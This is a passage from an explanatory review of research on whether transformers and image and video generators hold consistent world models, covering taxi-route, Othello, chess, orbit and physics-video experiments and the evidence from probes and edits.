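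### Taxi routes and two kinds of Othello game

Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on driving directions in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes adjusted for imaginary traffic, and one on random walks, all generated from taxi records and a street map. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. Nearly all the next turns the three models predicted were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

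The table shows how these models, and Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, did on the new measures. The last column shows how often a whole route or game was valid when each of the model's moves had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
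| Taxi routes adjusted for traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The Othello network trained on random games, which supplied most of the evidence from probes and edits, passes almost perfectly. The network trained on championship games fails, as do the two best route-finders.

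Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route was impossible without one. The map for the random-walk model had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others. About 20% of that model's routes were invalid in this test. When the researchers put random mistakes into the same share of correct routes, the map was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes by a model with a good map don't explain the result.

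However, the compression score depends heavily on the threshold. If a legal turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another, the pair fails, although the difference hardly matters. With a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walk model scored 0.79 for compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures. Its map is still inconsistent, but much less so than a score of 0.50 suggests.

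It is also unclear how much the randomness of the training data helped. The training sets included 91 million random walks but 2.9 million shortest routes, and far more random Othello games than expert ones, so the amount of data may explain part of the contrast. The test also suits random games better. Earlier moves in an expert game may reveal something about the players' style, so an ideal predictor of human play might give different probabilities after two games that reached the same board.

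Vafa and colleagues found inconsistencies in chatbots too. GPT-4 solved all their puzzles about seating three people when the clues were complete, but its compression score was only 0.21 when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible. Current models would probably do better on puzzles this small.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

A model might be consistent at its original task and still not use the same world state when it learns a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving trained models a little extra training on new tasks whose answers depended only on the world state. A model that had organised its knowledge around the world state should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state.

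Their main example was a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A planet's path says almost nothing about its own mass, so they supplied two true force values for each test system. They then used software to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a predictor that had access to the true state.

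A similar test on Othello used random yes-or-no labels for boards. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as a network that started from random weights. It scored lower than that network, 0.62 against 0.84, for telling different boards apart. The transformer tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. Predicting the next move requires no finer distinction, and the transformer receives the whole transcript again to predict the move after that.

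This result is compatible with the finding that probes can read the board. Extra training changes the network's weights, and the result depends on what the network learns most easily from a few examples, which may not include everything it represents. But it is evidence against the hope that a network with a readable board will automatically use that board for other tasks.

Another possible explanation for the gravity result is that the model had learned a different description of the orbits. Johannes Kepler described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simpler simulations with one planet at a time. When the network could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could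 use just two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the dimensions of the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for force. The network with the longer history made better predictions.

A network could fail a test for Newton's law and still have a consistent model of orbits. That model may work well for orbits but be of little use for calculating forces. Liu and colleagues don't think the original transformer had even a consistent model of orbits. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, and they found that it had learned only roughly which tokens stood for nearby positions.

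### Chess games chosen to cause errors

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at a model's most probable move. They call a model sound if that move is legal after every legal history. No one can check every history, but a single counterexample shows that a model isn't sound.

Researchers trained 24 transformers on chess games and had a program play White against each one. The program made only legal moves, choosing whichever one led the transformer to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models always replied with a legal move. In ordinary tests, models trained on 10 million games predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But the program forced one of these models, trained on random games, into an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent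 that played at random.

A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust, making an illegal move in about 39% of games. But when each game began with 30 random moves by each player, the figure rose to 86%. The model had apparently learned to keep to familiar kinds of position, where it rarely made mistakes.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried choosing White's moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the model relied on the board that the probe read, this should have caused many illegal moves. For the model trained on 10 million random games, it was less effective at causing them than choosing White's moves at random. When the model did make an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the probe had the right board even though the model made the wrong move.

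They conclude that the boards read by their probes have little causal role in most of these models. That may be too strong, because they probed only the last layer. The Othello edits showed that a board can stay readable in the last layers after a network has finished using it, so the chess models might use a board in their middle layers.

### Many small rules

None of these tests shows how a network computes the board. In 2024, researchers in a training programme run by Neel Nanda examined the parts of Othello-GPT that do this. Their interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just moved at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is wrong if one of those discs already belonged to the other player,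 but later layers usually correct the error.

Other units detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Units in three of the layers identified about 75% of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. The researchers also found "clock neurons", which respond mainly to the move number. These could help because some moves, such as a corner, can't be legal at the very start. The researchers could not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm alongside these rules, but thought it probably uses only the rules. This would fit Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that several circuits find legal moves.

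In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell compares such a collection to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles on circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. The collection gives mostly accurate answers, but it is neither compact nor easy to adapt, for instance to a ten-by-ten board. A larger board would be an unfair test of Othello-GPT itself, which has no tokens for the extra squares. But Mitchell's broader point is that a network with enough room for thousands of special cases has little need to find the general rule.

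Readers of the report replied that many local checks can amount to an algorithm. A computer chip, for example, adds two numbers with a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates, none of which adds the numbers on its own. An ordinary program that looks for legal moves also makes many local checks, and if it made them all at once, the result might look like a bag of unrelated rules. One reader suggested testing whether a short description could generate all the rules. If the same few patterns recur at every square, the network may be running a simple algorithm in parallel.

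The consistency scores support part of this reply. The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and produced valid games despite detours, so whatever rules it uses work together well enough to track a consistent game. Calling a network a "bag of heuristics" describes how it computes the board and does not by itself imply that the board is incoherent. But it is a reason to expect mistakes in unusual positions, where the rules that normally correct one another may not all apply.

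### What the test would mean for a picture

A still picture has no next move, so researchers would first have to decide what counts as a history and a continuation. One choice is to treat the prompt as the history and the picture as the continuation. "A lamp to the left of a chair" and "a chair to the right of a lamp" describe the same arrangement, so they should lead to the same range of pictures. The comparison would need many pictures for each prompt, because either prompt can correctly produce a brass lamp or a paper one.

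Starting noise is different, because it determines details that the prompt leaves open. Two noise samples usually produce different scenes, so they need not agree. Researchers could instead add different noise to the same computer-generated scene and check whether the restored pictures show the same objects in front. This would work only if enough of the original picture remained to determine their order.

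The test has to use pairs of inputs that differ as pictures but show the same scene. Comparing two runs that reach the same noisy grid at the same step with the same prompt would not help, because the network's output would be identical.

Two views of one room would be such a pair. The room's shape and contents should be consistent between them, but the generator would have to accept a camera position, as a version of the Rayworld network did. A generator that fills in missing parts of pictures would allow a test closer to the one for Othello. Suppose two pictures show houses of the same size but different colours, with the sun at the same height and the shadows missing. A consistent generator should fill in shadows of the same length. If the sun is lower in one picture, the shadow in that picture should be longer.

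An Othello program supplies the true state and a list of valid outputs, but researchers have neither for photographs. They can only estimate the sun's height, and countless arrangements of pixels would show a correct shadow. A diffusion model also doesn't directly give the probability of a finished picture, so there is no simple equivalent of the 0.01 threshold.

*From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026), a review, describes some substitute tests for models that generate sequences. One counts violations of known regularities, such as objects continuing to exist when hidden. Another checks whether any plausible action could have led from one predicted state to the next. These tests can catch impossible outputs without a list of all the possible ones. But they resemble a test of precision alone, so a generator that always drew the same correct scene would pass.

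Testing in pairs reduces that problem. *State World Models* (2026) uses 50 counterfactual pairs to test whether video generators follow rules, and scores the clips both separately and as pairs. A system that always showed the same outcome might get one clip in a pair right, but it should fail on the pair. Another AI model judges the clips, so the scores have the same weakness as estimated depth labels.

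### Synthetic worlds for image generators

Researchers can know the true state of a picture if they generate the training data themselves. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on pictures of a single shape, either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Each model received three numbers specifying these properties instead of a written prompt. The training data contained large red circles and three other kinds of picture, each differing from them in one property. The researchers then asked for the four combinations missing from the training data.

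The model learned to draw all four. It could draw those with two changed properties after about 20 passes through the training data, and the small blue triangle, which has three changed properties, after about 40. The last improvement looked sudden because a picture counts as correct only if every property is right. If a model gets each of three properties right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole picture right only 12.5% of the time. At 90% each, it gets the whole picture right about 73% of the time.

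In a different training set, one of the property values appeared only in pictures of triangles. The model drew triangles with that value even when the researchers asked for circles. Extra training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes made the model lose what it had already learned.

This comes closer to a distinction test than photographs do, because the researchers know which pictures should differ and how. But Okawa and colleagues' model receives the state as its input, whereas Othello-GPT has to infer it from the moves. Their world also has no rule that connects one property to another, the way flipping connects the discs on an Othello board. The researchers also decided that every combination was valid, but if small things are always triangles in the training data, a model that draws every small thing as a triangle has learned a rule that the data support. Okawa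 and colleagues compare their setup to research on mice, which can suggest explanations for larger systems but not confirm them.

*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025) adds the missing kind of rule. One of its artificial worlds relates the height of the sun to the length of a shadow, and another uses simplified reflection and refraction. A program can calculate the correct shadow length for any sun height, so researchers have a known state and a way to check the output.

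Such a world would allow a real compression test for a diffusion model. Researchers could keep the sun at one height, change everything that should not affect the shadow, and see whether the shadow's length stayed the same. Then they could move the sun and see whether the length changed by the right amount. No two shadows would match to the pixel, so researchers would need to allow for small errors, and their choice of tolerance would matter as much as the threshold did for the taxi routes.

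### Whether inconsistency rules out a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reject the idea that good behaviour defines a world model. They point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the program had a model of the game. The program would also score perfectly on the compression and distinction tests, so passing them can't show that a network represents the board.

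Failing a consistency test does not show that a system lacks a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat their equations as approximations and expect many networks to combine a world model with unreliable rules of thumb. They also define a "local" world model, which affects the output only for some inputs, and suspect that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. For example, a chess network could use a real representation of the board in ordinary games and something cruder after 30 random moves by each player. An error in an unusual position, or in a generated picture or video, is therefore compatible with a local world model.

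Both views seem right, but about different claims. People who say that a network "has a world model" often mean both that it uses an internal representation of the world and that it will cope with a detour, a strange opening or a new task. The edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT uses a board, but the taxi and chess models show that a readable state is poor evidence that a network will cope with unfamiliar situations.

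A defender of local world models could also explain away any failure by placing it outside the region where the model applies. To prevent this, researchers would have to name the region before testing. For example, they might predict that an image generator will draw correct shadows for one object on a flat floor with a single light, but make errors when there is a second light. They could then edit the represented position of a light in both kinds of scene. If the shadow did not follow the light even in the single-light scene, the claim that the generator has a local world model there would fail.

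## Geometry and physics errors in generated images and video

Photographs follow certain geometric rules whatever they show, so researchers can check a generated picture for errors without knowing what scene it is supposed to depict. One rule concerns parallel lines. Suppose the camera is at the origin and faces along the third axis, so that a point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the picture at (X/Z, Y/Z). A straight line through (a, b, c) in the direction (p, q, r) contains the points (a + tp, b + tq, c + tr), which appear at

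( (a + tp) / (c + tr), (b + tq) / (c + tr) )

As t grows, this approaches (p/r, q/r), whatever the values of a, b and c. All lines with the same direction therefore converge on the same vanishing point. If the edge of a rug at the bottom left of a picture is parallel in the scene to the top of a bookcase at the far right, both must point to the same vanishing point. Similarly, all the shadows cast by one lamp must lead away from it.

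### Shadows and lines in still pictures

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated pictures follow these rules. They captioned photographs of rooms and streets, then generated new pictures from the captions with Kandinsky 3. An ordinary classifier given the pixels could tell the generated rooms from the real ones almost perfectly. To rule out clues such as odd textures, they tested three other classifiers on the pictures where the first did no better than guessing. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only line segments, and the third a perspective field, which records how each part of a picture is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

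Each classifier's score is how often it ranks a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random photograph, where 0.5 is chance. On the selected pictures, the line classifier scored 0.82 for rooms and the perspective classifier scored 0.84 for streets. The classifiers also worked on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on those from DeepFloyd IF. All five generators came out in 2023. Of the selected indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, 54% were caught by all three classifiers and 2% by none.

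A classifier can tell generated images from real ones by any difference between the two groups, even one that isn't an error. Generated rooms might contain fewer long lines, for example, or show the far wall straight on more often. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of this kind did better than chance but worse than the full classifiers. They also mapped which regions had influenced the classifiers' decisions and found mistakes there, such as two chairs whose shadows implied different lamps. These examples show that the errors exist, but the classifiers' scores don't measure how common they are.

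Sarkar and colleagues cite the depth maps in Stable Diffusion as evidence that generators capture some geometry, but conclude that the models can't fully use it to make accurate pictures. The two findings are compatible. The layers where Chen and colleagues' depth probe worked well had grids of 16 by 16 cells, so each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels of the finished picture. With a map that coarse, a wall can be correctly placed behind a sofa while the lines on the wall still point in slightly wrong directions.

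Newer image generators still make such mistakes. *ControlVP* (2025), which presents a method for correcting perspective, reports that parallel lines in generated pictures of buildings often fail to share a vanishing point. It names Stable Diffusion and Imagen among the models with geometric problems. *TerraVis* (2026), an automatic checker, found visual inconsistencies in FLUX.2-dev images that human raters had missed. It also raised false alarms about images from FLUX.2-dev and Nano Banana Pro, so neither people nor software can yet count these errors reliably.

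### Motion outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of coloured shapes. Separate sets of videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball flying sideways while falling. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. Software then measured the balls' velocities and compared them with the simulator's.

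For constant motion, the largest model tested on all three tasks had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the range of speeds and sizes used in training. This is close to perfect, since the measuring software alone produced an error of 0.010 on the true films. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427. Neither using a larger model nor increasing the training set from 30,000 to 3 million films reliably reduced this error.

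When the training films contained only slow and fast balls, the models tended to speed up or slow down a ball of medium speed until it resembled one of them. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers narrowed the gap between the two speeds. In another test, a model trained on balls with speeds of 2.5 to 4 made slower balls move too fast. When the training data also included mirror images of the films, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round and moved left.

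Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training case and do not learn a general law. But a speed of 1 to the right is closer to 2.5 to the right than to 2.5 to the left, so "closest" can't refer to velocity alone. To find out which properties matter, they trained models on pairs of properties that always went together, such as red balls and blue squares, then tested them on mismatched pairs. Given frames of a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square straight afterwards. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 such tests. Comparing the properties two at a time showed that the model was most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, velocity and shape.

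Shape may come last because it affects so few pixels. A ball that just fits inside a square covers π/4 of it, or about 79%, so swapping one for the other changes only about a fifth of the square's area, whereas a new colour changes all of it. Pixel count doesn't explain why size ranks above velocity, since a ball moving at the wrong speed soon stops overlapping its correct position. No object in the training films changed shape partway through, so the models broke a regularity that held in every film, even if the training data arguably made "blue things are square" a reasonable rule.

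More varied training data did help when the test scenes recombined familiar parts. Human judges found 67% of the generated videos of several kinds of object falling and colliding physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations of objects, but only 10% when it had trained on 60.

### Video generators in late 2026

Kang and colleagues' models had at most 456 million weights, and current generators are much better. In November 2026, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQ2QBench*, tested eight of them, including the proprietary models Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3. Each generator received a first frame and a prompt. Some tests compared two videos to check the response to a change, such as whether a ball released from higher up lands later. Others measured one object over time. A ball that falls from rest should satisfy

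h₂ / h₁ = (t₂ / t₁)²

where h is the distance fallen after time t. A third kind compared two objects in the same video. The periods of two pendulums, for example, should have the same ratio as the square roots of their lengths. For the measured ratios, the score is

exp(−|log(observed ratio / predicted ratio)|)

so a ratio twice as large as it should be, or half as large, scores 0.5. The table gives the score for MiniMax-H3 first and Seedance 2.5 second.

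| Area of physics | Response to a change | One object over time | Two objects compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and energy | 0.57, 0.56 | 0.71, 0.74 | 0.62, 0.67 |
| Oscillation and statics | 0.43, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.63, 0.72 |
| Fluids | 0.62, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.76 | 0.59, 0.63 |
| Optics and geometry | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.57 |
| Electromagnetism | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.60 |
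| Heat | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.95 |

The models were worst at responding to changes in optics and geometry. When the incoming ray changed, the six open-weight models almost never redirected the reflected or refracted ray correctly, and the two proprietary models did so about half the time or less. Heat and electromagnetism may be easier because a dial or needle often shows the answer.

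The two leading models also made objects in the same scene behave too much alike in 77% of MiniMax-H3's videos and 74% of Seedance 2.5's. On a logarithmic scale, the median MiniMax-H3 video showed 17% of the predicted difference between objects, and the median Seedance 2.5 video showed 33%. If one pendulum should take twice as long to swing as another, it would take only 1.12 times as long at 17% and 1.26 times as long at 33%.

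*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests the same two proprietary models and six others on a separate set of 40 tasks. The best overall score was 57.76 out of 100. Models also lose points when objects disappear or become impossible to track, so not all the missing points represent a broken physical law.

### Probes for impossible events

A generator could make these mistakes and still have the relevant information in its activations. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for that information using existing clips, some of which show impossible events. In one, an object goes behind a screen and is gone when the screen moves. In others, objects change shape while hidden or pass through each other.

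To probe a diffusion model on an existing clip, researchers need to know what the model's intermediate states would have been if it had generated that clip. Adding random noise to the clip gives only a rough substitute, because the model might never pass through that noisy version on its way to the clip. Esmati and colleagues instead ran the generating process backwards, which they call reverse sampling. Their models learn a velocity v, which specifies how a noisy video Z should change at each moment. To generate a video, the software starts from noise and repeats

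next Z = Z + h × v(Z)

where h is the length of a step. To go backwards, it starts from the compressed clip and repeats

previous Z = Z − h × v(Z)

This is an approximation, because an exact reversal would use the velocity at the previous Z, which isn't known yet. Suppose v(Z) = Z and h = 0.1. A forward step takes 1 to 1.1, but the backward step takes 1.1 to 0.99, missing by 0.01. With h = 0.01, it misses by 0.0001. Covering the same distance then takes ten times as many steps, so the total error is about a tenth as large.

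Esmati and colleagues ran the generation process backward for 100 steps and trained linear probes on activations from the halfway point to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. For Wan, a video generator with 1.3 billion weights, the probes averaged 81.27% accuracy across two benchmarks. Probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, which learned by predicting missing parts of videos, reached 71.36%. Probes on the compressed clips from the VAE were right 50% of the time, which is chance. Probes on two other generators, CogVideoX and LTX, also beat those on V-JEPA 2.

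Accuracy depended on following the path closely. It fell from 82% to 57% when the software took 20 steps instead of 100, even though the software could still reconstruct the clip from the recovered noise. The result also depended on the clips, since the generators had no clear advantage on a newer benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, where every network scored between about 55% and 68%.

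The study reports no control with an untrained network. Detecting that an object has vanished requires comparing frames. The video transformer does this, but a linear probe on the VAE's output may be unable to. Some of the improvement over 50% could therefore come from the transformer mixing information between frames, which it would do even with random weights. Impossible clips are also unusual, and a network trained on ordinary film may produce different activations for any clip that is hard to predict. A probe could detect that difference even if the network doesn't represent objects or solidity.

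Esmati and colleagues argue that these models encode physical structure even when their videos violate it. However, they tested their probes on benchmark clips and relied on other studies for evidence that generated videos violate physics. They did not check whether Wan's activations mark an event as impossible, such as an object vanishing, while Wan is generating it.

They also read the ball's starting position and speed from Kang and colleagues' simulated videos, with an R² of at least 0.99 for position and 0.88 to 0.99 for speed. Both are easy to work out from the first few frames, so these results are weaker evidence of learned physics than those for hidden objects.

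To find out which parts of a generator affect plausibility, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of layers at a time:

new x = x + α × s × random noise

Here x stands for the activations, s for how much they vary at that position, and α was 0.5. Esmati and colleagues generated a video with the damaged block, ran it backwards through the model and scored it with the plausibility probe. In Wan, damage to the early blocks lowered the score most, especially around blocks 3 to 5, whereas the probes worked best at block 22. They infer that the network establishes physical structure early and that this structure becomes easy to read later. But damage near the start of a network disrupts everything after it, including colours and textures. Random noise can show only where the network is fragile, unlike an edit to a single disc in Othello-GPT.

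### Abilities that prompts do not reach

Experiments on small models show more directly that a generator can draw something ordinary prompts fail to produce. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The prompts were lists of numbers for colour and size. At intervals during training, the researchers tried ordinary prompts and two alternatives. In the first, they added the direction for a property, such as blue, to the encoded prompt. In the second, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt itself, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

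Both interventions worked in every run from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never in others. No method worked much before 6,000 steps, so the interventions could not force a blue circle out of a network that hadn't learned to draw one. When the researchers put the network's prompt encoder from the end of a successful run into earlier versions, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point as the interventions. The rest of the network had therefore learned to draw small blue circles before the encoder learned to turn prompts into the right input for drawing them.

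The delay was much longer with photographs of faces. Park and colleagues left women in hats out of the training pictures, and ordinary prompts still failed to produce them after 2 million steps, although interventions did. Incomplete captions can cause similar failures. When the researchers hid the word "red" in more and more captions of red triangles, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones.

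Cosmos3-Super, a much larger system from Nvidia, has a related problem. It uses two linked networks to answer questions in text and generate video. In *One Model, Two Physical Stories*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested it in both text and video on questions about simple experiments, such as how high a ball should bounce. All 22 text answers were correct. When the prompts gave the physical values but not the outcome, only 1 of 24 measurable bounce videos was close to correct, and none of the 32 pendulum videos was.

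The videos depended much more on how the prompt described the outcome than on the numbers that determine it. On a ramp with little friction, a cube that should have slid stayed still in all eight videos. It also stayed still when the prompt said it would slide. It moved in three videos when the prompt gave the distance, and in six when the prompt also specified positions over time. When the prompt falsely said that a pendulum would hang motionless, the pendulum swung in three videos instead of seven.

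### Why the output falls short of the activations

One explanation is that the generator doesn't use the information that the probes read. This was true of the board in the one-layer Othello network, and may be true of the disc positions that Brodjian and colleagues probed in Rayworld. The depth edits in Stable Diffusion are evidence against this explanation, at least for the rough layout. It remains possible for finer geometry and for the plausibility signal in video generators, since nobody has made targeted edits to either.

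Cosmos3-Super could give the correct bounce height in a written answer, so its video error may be a case of unused information. But the system may calculate the height only when it writes out an answer, in which case the information was not there during video generation. Probing the text network while the video network runs would settle which explanation is right.

Alternatively, generators may rely on local rules that don't combine into a consistent scene. The closest parallels among language models are Othello-GPT's bag of heuristics and the taxi models' impossible streets. Kang and colleagues also cite work in which language models did arithmetic by imitating similar training examples. In image generators, the rules could resemble the patch mosaics of small convolutional networks, where each region fits its neighbours but not distant parts of the image. Sarkar and colleagues suspect something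 similar, because correct shadows and perspective require precise coordination over long distances.

The newest video results fit this explanation fairly well. In Cui and colleagues' tests, comparisons between two objects scored lower than measurements of one object in 42 of 48 combinations of model and area of physics. This would be expected if a generator gave each object a typical motion without relating it to the others. However, comparisons between two objects are also harder to measure, because the objects may be at different distances from the camera.

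Using local spatial rules is different from imitating similar training cases. A network could keep a whole frame consistent and still copy an unsuitable training video. Researchers could test for local rules by comparing pairs of lines that should be parallel in the scene and checking whether pairs farther apart in the picture miss their common vanishing point by more. If the error didn't grow with distance, local rules would be a much less plausible explanation for perspective errors. A network could also combine local rules with a coarse depth map, using the map to control the layout and the rules to fill in the edges.

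The third explanation is that the request never properly reached the part of the network that draws. The counterpart in language models is a finding, cited by Park and colleagues, that models did much better on a set of difficult tasks when the prompt asked them to work through the steps first. Park and colleagues' small diffusion models provide the best evidence for this explanation in image generators. For larger generators, *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) offers a way to measure the problem by describing the same layout twice, once from the camera's point of view and once relative to an object in the scene. For example, a cup on the left of the picture might be on the right-hand side of a person facing the camera. If a generator draws the layout correctly from the first description but not the second, it can draw the arrangement, so the fault lies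 in interpreting the words.

Problems with the text can't explain the perspective errors, since a caption for a kitchen doesn't say where the lines should meet. They also can't explain Kang and colleagues' results with simulated balls, because those models received only frames. Local rules better explain the perspective errors, while the ball errors are more likely due to imitation of training cases. Prompts matter most when a test depends on a number or an unusual combination in the text.

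Prompts can also make a generator look better than it is. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a video may fall only because the prompt described it falling. Cosmos3-Super often followed false descriptions as well, so a correct video is weak evidence of physical knowledge when the prompt states the outcome.
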